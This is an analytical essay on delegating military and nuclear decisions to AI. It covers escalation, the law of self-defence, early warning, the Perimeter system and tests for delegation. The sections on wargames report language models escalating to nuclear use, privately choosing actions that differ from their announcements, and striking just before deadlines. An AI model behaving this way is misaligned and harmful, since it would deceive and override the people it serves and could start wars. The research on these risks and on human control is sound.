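A war can also make delegation look justified before anyone has measured how accurate the machines were. The number of targets is public within hours, but finding out how many were wrong may take months, and governments may never say. People whose opinion depends on accuracy could therefore come to favour delegation without knowing the error rate. People who object on principle are less likely to change their minds, but they object mostly to machines that kill without human involvement.

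Even that objection may have exceptions. Lone Star's respondents were overwhelmingly unwilling to let AI choose targets without human intervention, but they were more willing to accept computer control in self-defence. When they had to pick one policy for all situations, they most often chose one in which a person guides the computer and the computer makes fast decisions alone.

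## What happens when machines propose or choose escalation?

The public seems most willing to accept computer control in self-defence, but this is also where a machine's quick decision could most easily start a war. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles protects a ship's crew. If it misidentifies a neighbouring country's patrol aircraft as a missile and shoots it down, the two countries may be fighting the same day.

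### How escalation differs from a single strike

Planners can judge many of a strike's effects from physical facts, such as where the bomb will land and who is nearby. The effect of an escalation depends much more on how the opponent interprets it. If a government moves bombers to a forward base as a warning, the opponent may back down, ignore the move, or conclude that an attack is coming and strike first.

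A 2023 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the event that caused it, as when a software fault makes a drone fire. It is inadvertent when someone acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other side to find the action escalatory, as when a government sends surveillance drones near a neighbour's coast and the neighbour thinks it is preparing a landing. Testing can reduce accidents, but inadvertent escalation can happen even when every system works as designed.

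Escalation also has political stakes, so the decision normally belongs to political leaders, who answer to the public for the result and may know about secret talks or an ally's doubts. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A program set to attack the launcher whenever a drone was shot down would have attacked regardless of the expected deaths.

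### How a machine can escalate a crisis

A weapon can escalate a conflict most directly by firing automatically at a supposed threat. When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, the governments involved were allies and could hold an inquiry. The same mistake against a rival's aircraft during a crisis could lead the rival to retaliate before anyone had examined the data.

Software can also escalate a conflict by ranking the options that leaders see. Annett (2026) writes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that AI can filter information, rank options and speed up commitment in ways that "compress opportunities for political intervention". A program that ranks options by military effect will tend to put a strike above a phone call to the other government, and may omit the option of waiting a day.

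A third danger is that two machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the worry about such "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive US share prices down by several per cent within minutes, before they mostly recovered. Exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, but armed forces can't undo a missile strike. They also can't properly test for the problem, because each side keeps its software secret.

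### Two defensive rules that trigger each other

In this invented example, countries A and B both patrol a strait. A flies unarmed surveillance drones equipped with jammers and has missiles on its coast. B has a radar and an interceptor launcher with a crew of six on an island. Both sides let software respond to threats while an operator supervises.

| Seconds | What happens | Why the software's rule counts it as defence |
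|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's radar locks on to one of A's drones | B needs to identify an unknown aircraft |
| 2 | A's drone jams the radar | A radar lock often comes just before a missile |
| 4 | B's launcher fires an interceptor at the drone | Jamming often comes just before an air attack |
| 20 | The interceptor destroys the drone | |
| 22 | A fires a missile at the launcher | The launcher has attacked and may fire again |
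| 60 | The missile kills the launcher's crew | |

If each operator needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, A's operator is ready to decide 8 seconds after A's missile launches, and B's operator is ready even later. Both operators are on the loop throughout, but neither makes a decision. Each side's records would also support its claim that the other side started the exchange, since A's records begin with a hostile radar lock and B's begin with an attack on its radar.

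Changing one rule would break the chain. A's drone could turn away when a radar locks on to it, or A could require a person's approval before attacking a launcher with people beside it. A might lose some drones under either rule.

The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose A always answers B's last action with one *a* times as severe, and B answers A's with one *b* times as severe. After *n* rounds, the severity has been multiplied by

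(a × b)ⁿ

The conflict therefore grows whenever a × b is more than 1. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the severity doubles about every nine rounds, even though B always does less to A than A has just done to B. If a round takes a day, diplomats have about nine days before the severity first doubles. If it takes four seconds, they have about 36 seconds. Real armed forces don't follow such neat rules, but the arithmetic shows that speed can be dangerous even when machines are no more aggressive than people.

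### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve to the other side.

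That signal is risky because an opponent can't see a software setting the way it can watch bombers leave a base. A government that switched its weapons to automatic as a warning would have to announce it and be believed, or it would take on the extra danger without deterring anyone. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects a stronger response for killing soldiers than for destroying drones.

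RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that machine speed might cause escalation, but not how often it would.

### Early experiments with language models

Researchers have since run games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, choose the moves. The experiments published in 2024 used models that their developers have replaced, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

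Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination, or 150 in all. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. The results for the neutral start were:

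| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear attacks as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | None |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 7.1% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days in any scenario. They also built up their forces even though disarming was an option. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training and was never meant for the public, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

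A government that chose an AI adviser by its average escalation score would have picked the wrong model. The average doesn't show the most important difference between the models, whether they used nuclear weapons. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average but sometimes used them, while GPT-4 scored more than twice as high and never did.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which most of these studies do not do. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the first move, teams advised the president on rules of engagement, including how to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for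 each version of the set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI weapon select targets automatically more often than the experts did, but all three models also more often ordered their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. Among teams that took a de-escalatory action in the first move, 65% of the human teams took an aggressive action in the second, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. With only 48 human teams, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

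This study's results are more mixed than some later papers suggest when they cite it as showing that language models are much more aggressive than experts. A clearer weakness was that the models couldn't imitate different kinds of people. Describing a team's members all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the team's choices. The simulated team members also hardly ever disagreed, even when told to, so a leader who used such a model to imitate a cabinet debate would hear the same opinion repeated.

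### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes the simulation replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, to represent an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

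At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the less extreme action it had chosen. The threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly.

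Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. In the nine games without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated so little that it lost all four of its games against other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, it won six of its eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from nuclear posturing to beyond an explicit threat of strategic attack. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes just before time ran out. Gemini had predicted conventional fighting because of GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

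Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully isolate the effect of time. But the possible effect of deadlines matters for any staff that tests software before buying it, because a model that looks cautious in an open-ended exercise might give very different advice when its prompt includes a deadline.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

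Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap in severity between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory, and a nuclear strike could win the game outright. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. Some included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile described him as highly tolerant of risk. Payne had no human players, who might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules.

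League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, used a different game design in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them write their own moves and set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the dispute escalated to nuclear use.

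They ran only a few games of each version, so the result could be partly luck. They also can't tell whether the earlier restraint came from the lack of a set goal or from the freedom to write moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Even if the lack of a goal was the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because a government that asks software for advice in a crisis will usually give it a goal.

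Payne's results also suggest that escalation depends partly on the model, because the models behaved differently when each played both sides under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so the rules didn't force the models to use nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is that the rules and goals push all the models towards escalation, but affect some more than others. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

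### Do instructions make models safer?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
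|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 28% |
| A lower temperature (0.5 instead of 1) | 38% |
| An almost minimal temperature (0.01) | 48% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks fell to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but that conclusion is too strong for an experiment on one small model. If ten independent runs contain no nuclear attack, the true rate could still be as high as about one run in four, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because in Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents took advantage.

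Telling a model to avoid escalation doesn't always make it more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without a list of the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because protecting Americans came first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't fire more often, but they became less likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. Asking a model to write about de-escalation before it acts may therefore work better than adding "avoid escalation" to a list of competing aims, though the two experiments differ too much to prove it.

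### From the games to a real crisis

Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, and that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, models that learned about nuclear war only from text may not have inherited all of that restraint. A model also has no family in the city it threatens. Nobody dies in a simulation, but human players know that too, and Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to choose more cautious actions than the models in their study did.

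Models differ in how readily they escalate, so general conclusions about them are unsafe. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Running one model many times doesn't reveal its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

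Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A real crisis would differ from past ones, and those differences might matter a great deal.

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and a more realistic use is advising a leader who has a staff. The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these language-model experiments tested that arrangement. People might reject an alarming recommendation, as the West Point cadets often rejected correct advice about aircraft. They might also give it more weight when hurried, as the pathologists did. A useful experiment would give some expert teams a model's advice and others none, under the same deadline, and compare how far the two groups escalated.

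### Could machines calm a crisis?

Machines could give leaders more time. If software recognises a missile launch sooner than analysts can, the government has longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues examine this argument for nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes usually separates launch from impact. They reply that a false alarm would be so catastrophic that people must check the machine's report, and that the checking may use up the time saved:

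time gained = time saved on analysis − extra time spent checking the software

If software cuts the analysis from eight minutes to one but people need five minutes to check it, leaders gain two minutes. If the check takes ten, they lose three. Whether leaders gain time depends on how quickly an independent source, such as a second type of sensor, can confirm the warning. Checking takes longer when nobody can easily see why the system raised the alarm.

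Machines also don't panic. A program that kept repeating "climbing, civilian transponder" might have stopped the crew of the *Vincennes* from shooting down the airliner. But a machine that doesn't panic can still have poor judgement. GPT-5.2 calmly described its last-minute nuclear strikes as controlled and limited.

Machines may be most useful in preparing for a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues point out that language models could let governments test many more ways to deter an opponent or avoid inadvertent escalation than they can with human wargames, which are slow and expensive. Staffs could then spend months examining the ideas before a crisis, without the time pressure of a live decision.

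### What the UN Charter requires

The law of war governs how armed forces fight, while a separate body of law, based on the United Nations Charter of 1945, governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that defends itself must report to the Council immediately.

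Customary law adds that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Many lawyers also require immediacy, so the response can't come long after the attack has ended. Proportionality here limits the whole response to what is needed to stop or repel the attack, unlike the separate targeting rule of the same name, which applies to each strike.

| Question | What software can supply | What people have to judge |
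|---|---|---|
| Has an armed attack occurred? | Tracks, launch points, damage reports | Whether the incident was deliberate and serious enough |
| Who is responsible? | The type of weapon and where it came from | Whether a state directed the people who fired it |
| Is force necessary? | Which forces and options are available | Whether talks or a warning could end the danger |
| Is the response proportionate? | The likely effects of each option | How much force would stop the attack |

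States disagree about how serious an incident must be to justify force in self-defence. The International Court of Justice has distinguished armed attacks from lesser incidents on a frontier, while the United States claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. States also disagree about whether they may act before an attack happens. Governments that accept self-defence against an imminent attack often cite a formula from the *Caroline* affair, a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain. It requires a need so urgent that it leaves "no moment for deliberation". A government whose weapons react in two seconds shouldn't be able to meet that test merely because its own software left no time to think.

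A false alarm could lead a state to use force in the honest but mistaken belief that it is under attack, which Amoroso and colleagues call putative self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can justify the response. In 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence for attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, partly because the United States hadn't proved that Iran was behind the missile and the mine that had damaged two ships. A court applying the same standard might also find a confidence score of 0.94 insufficient, and it might not rule until after the war had ended.

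### Why hostile intent is hard to automate

Soldiers can defend themselves without waiting for a ruling from the capital. American rules of engagement let units respond to a hostile act, such as a shot, and to hostile intent, which they define as the threat of imminent force. Sensors can detect many hostile acts, but hostile intent has to be inferred from behaviour that can have several explanations. A jet that flies straight at a ship and doesn't answer radio calls might be attacking, testing the ship's reactions, or lost with a broken radio.

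The right reading of an approach also depends on politics. A crew that would treat it as routine during an announced exercise may see a threat an hour after an ultimatum expires. Programmers can give software a field for "level of tension", but the person who fills it in makes much of the judgement. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A ship that turns its guns away or slows down may be trying to de-escalate, but a program trained to spot threats may register only that the ship is still within range.

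Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose software checks every hour whether a neighbour is about to launch a surprise attack, and it raises a false alarm in one out of every 10,000 hours when no attack is coming. A year has 8,760 hours, so it would raise about 44 false alarms in 50 years. If the neighbour attacked once in that time and the software detected it, only one alarm in 45 would be real. Developers would also have very few real examples to train the software on.

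An opponent can learn the rule as well. If a system fires on any boat that comes within 500 metres at high speed, an enemy can approach slowly to attack it, or send in a fishing boat at high speed and film the shooting as a pretext for war.

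## Can any part of a nuclear decision be delegated?

Machines already carry out parts of a nuclear decision. American satellites detect missile launches automatically, and land-based missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed order. People handle most of the steps in between, and in a Russian attack they would have less than half an hour to complete them.

### From launch to impact

The times below come from Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which describes how the US would respond to a Russian missile attack. Blair was a US missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command. The last column lists possible uses of AI, not known projects.

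| Minutes after launch | What happens | What is automatic now | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust | Detection and sending the data | Telling exhaust from other heat or light |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | People make the report | Estimating the confidence |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call advisers into a conference | People make the calls | Summarising the evidence |
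| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends a response | People give the briefing | Preparing and ranking options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack | Computers predict where the missiles will land | Combining radar and satellite data |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides | Nothing | Predicting the enemy's reaction |
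| 17 to 20 | The Pentagon war room checks the president's identity code, then writes and sends the order | People write the order | Very little, since the order is half the length of a tweet |
| 20 to 27 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles, which then launch | The firing sequence | Very little |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | | |

Blair's timetable gives the president a one-minute briefing and up to seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, while *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives fewer than ten. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, in which case a decision at minute 17 would come too late.

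The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. Advisers can give advice, but they must then transmit and carry out the order (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it did not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is at stake. To judge whether that case has arisen, the president has to know whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it.

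### AI in early warning

Blair's timetable suggests that faster analysis would give the president little extra time. The satellite data arrive at minute 1 and the warning teams report at minute 4, so even instant analysis would save only three minutes, and checking the software's conclusion could easily use those up. Ground radars can't confirm an attack until the missiles come into view, from about minute 10, however fast the software is. Staff may spend another five minutes getting the president and advisers on the line, and better communications might shorten that more than AI would.

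Accuracy is a better argument for AI. A program that compares several kinds of sensor data might recognise that a rocket is harmless or a signal is faulty when a tired officer would not. In its *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Congress sees an opportunity for AI to strengthen early-warning networks.

But no recordings of a large nuclear attack exist, so developers would have to train the software on simulations and test launches. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, warns in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that a system that performs well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations. It adds that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that the software ignores particular threats, and that the damage might stay hidden until a crisis. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions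 on Military Use of AI*, reports a similar worry among former military officials that corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker outside Moscow. Relations with the United States were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Shortly after midnight, the satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

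Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

The incident is strong evidence against connecting a warning system directly to a launch order. The system reported an attack with high confidence and was wrong, and Petrov rejected the report because such an attack made no sense as an American plan. But he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Russian officials have since said that one source of warning would not have been enough for a nuclear response.

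The Petrov incident also shows how much can depend on who is on duty. Petrov said that he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He thought one of them might have reported an attack in his place. A program could have applied his first rule, that five missiles are too few for a real attack, if someone had thought to write it.

That rule would have failed in an American incident four years earlier. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning system, and screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing. An independent source of evidence therefore seems a more reliable safeguard than an officer's sense of what an attack should look like, though someone still has to trust that evidence over the alarm.

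### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects most of the official statements on AI and nuclear weapons. The table gives their key wording, along with the relevant American legislation and a UN resolution.

| Who and when | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint policy statement |
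| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political understanding |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act | The use of AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions" | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | Resolution, not binding |
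| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | National report |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| US Senate committee, June 2026 | No use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Draft for fiscal 2027, not law by early December |

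Countries made their 2026 statements separately. India said in February that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan also supports this principle. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea. In July, the association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

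The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than most of these statements. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

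France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three countries also repeated their own promise of human control, so they were rejecting this resolution rather than the principle. Even some supporters found the text vague. Switzerland said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the resolution did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

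Russia opposed the resolution because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first, RSIS reports. In a position paper on military AI, Russia (2026) argues, as it has in the talks on autonomous weapons, that each state should choose its own form of human control, which need not be direct. The forms it lists are testing in real conditions, limits on a system's targets, area and duration, and the ability to intervene and switch the system off. It considers new restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, and it rejects "explainability" as a subjective idea that does not belong in the talks. Other governments therefore can't tell from Russia's promise of a decisive human role which steps a person must take.

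### What the promises leave open

Suppose a program reports with high confidence at minute 4 that 200 missiles are on their way. At minute 9, software ranks an immediate counterattack above waiting for more evidence. The president accepts the top-ranked option at minute 17, and officers send the order. This satisfies the agreement between Biden and Xi, because a person decided to use nuclear weapons, and section 1638, because people carried out the decision. But if the missiles don't exist, the president has still started a nuclear war by mistake.

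The 2022 statement is stronger because "informing" covers the warning and the briefing as well as the order. But it doesn't define human involvement. An officer who reads a confidence score and repeats it to the president is involved, even with no way to check the score. Automation bias makes such involvement less useful as a safeguard.

American law deliberately leaves the same gap. Encode, a campaign group that helped to write section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Senate committee's draft would turn the rule on launch decisions into a prohibition, but Liang notes that it omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

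Presidents have always depended on other people's summaries. Today, the head of Strategic Command decides how to describe the threat and which option to recommend. But the president can ask that officer how sure the radar teams are, or what would happen if the United States waited. A program may give no useful answer to such questions. If the same software both assesses the attack and ranks the responses, one mistake will affect both. The software might also favour escalation, as language models often did in nuclear crisis games.

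A promise about the evidence given to leaders would close more of the gap than another promise about the launch order. For example, governments could agree that no alert may reach a leader on the basis of AI analysis alone, and that every list of options must include waiting. Other countries couldn't easily verify compliance, because states keep their warning systems secret, but existing promises are also hard to verify.

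### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union came closer than any other country is known to have come to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Blair described it publicly in 1993, and much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it. In his account, it worked like this:

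1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military command. If it could, it waited.
4. If the links were dead, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

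Yarynich said that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, though some accounts describe the system as fully automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but how it works now is not public.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who receives a doubtful warning may fear that it will soon be too late to respond. If retaliation will follow even after the leader's death, the leader has less reason to hurry. By this argument, delegating retaliation in advance gives the leader more time to judge the warning before deciding whether to launch.

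The crew in the bunker is a less convincing safeguard. They would be cut off from their commanders and have little independent evidence to check whether nuclear weapons had hit their country, as their instruments indicated. They could refuse to launch, which a machine would not do, but they might not be able to make an informed decision. Under Russia's current position, switching the system on beforehand might count as sufficient human control.

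Perimeter is weak evidence that automatic retaliation deters an attack, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a system can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence scholars, argued for a US equivalent in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks. They warned that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and proposed an AI-based system with responses that leaders had decided in advance. The underlying argument is that a machine would make the threat of retaliation more credible, because it would still respond if the president were killed before giving an order. An attacker may otherwise hope to escape retaliation that way, or because a surviving leader might see no point in killing millions of people once deterrence has failed.

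One reply is that the United States can retaliate without hurrying. Most of its deployed warheads are on submarines, which an attack on the missile silos can't destroy. In Blair's timetable, the submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes proposals to absorb an attack and respond with the remaining forces, which would allow more time and reduce the danger of acting on a false alarm. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, because an attacker would have to be almost sure that no submarine would fire.

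This reply is incomplete, because a submarine crew needs an order and the attack may have killed everyone who could give one. But a government can delegate that decision to people. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open them if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander can spend hours or days trying to find out what has happened before acting on the letter.

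The risk of error is the most serious objection. If an accidental launch would be as terrible as a deliberate attack, automatic retaliation is worthwhile only if

annual chance of a false launch < reduction in the annual chance of an attack

Suppose, as an invented example, that the system cuts the chance of an attack from 3 in 10,000 a year to 2 in 10,000. The chance of a false launch must then be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 30,000 years without a false launch (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Engineers could run simulations much faster, but they could only simulate the false alarms they had thought of, and the designers of the Soviet satellites had apparently not allowed for sunlight on clouds.

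## By what tests can decisions be sorted for delegation?

The case against automatic nuclear retaliation involves comparing the risk that a machine acts by mistake with the risk that a person acts too late. Commanders can make the same comparison for smaller decisions, and researchers have proposed several lists of questions to help. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a Center for Naval Analyses study for the US Navy, collects 565 questions under 13 headings, intended for engineers writing requirements and staffs planning missions. An officer with a decision to make needs a shorter list, and seven tests cover most of what matters.

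### Seven tests

One test compares the time available with the time a competent person needs. Ghanem (2026) uses the ratio of the two in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for civil cyber defence. If an officer needs seven minutes to review a target and the chance to act lasts 90 seconds, she can't approve each action properly. Ghanem says the choice is then between letting the machine act within limits that a person set beforehand and not automating the action at all. The US exemption for time-critical defence against attacks on ships and bases takes the first option.

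Ghanem considers reversibility the most important test, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a general framework from Google DeepMind, also calls for stricter control over irreversible tasks, and contrasts drafting an email with sending it. A military equivalent would be the contrast between pointing a radar at an aircraft and firing at it. The time a correction takes also matters. A supply truck that turns round after an hour has wasted some fuel, but an hour of jamming could kill people if it blocks a hospital's radio.

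Checking a machine's output requires evidence that the machine didn't produce. Anyone can count shells to check a stock figure, but nobody can look up how a foreign government will react to a strike. A second program helps only if it tends to miss different mistakes from the first. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of the system's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the checker misses

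A ratio of 1 means that the human and the machine fail independently. Suppose an officer misses 20% of the errors that testers plant in a target list but 60% of the errors that the targeting software makes. Her ratio is 3, and she catches only half as many of the software's errors as her test score suggests. Ghanem warns that people lose their independence if they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

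A machine's past performance is a useful guide only if conditions are similar. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The line's location was known, but testing hadn't revealed how crossing it would affect the software. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for civilian teams of people and AI, treats a system as unproven at any task it has never done, whatever it has achieved elsewhere. Stumborg and colleagues add that a mission may last longer or cover more ground than its planners assumed when they assessed the risks.

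Military systems also face adversaries who try to fool them. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists a thinking adversary among three factors that separate military robots from civilian ones. An enemy can feed a system false data, break into it, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Predictability is therefore both useful and risky, because if a commander can predict exactly when a weapon will fire, an enemy may be able to as well.

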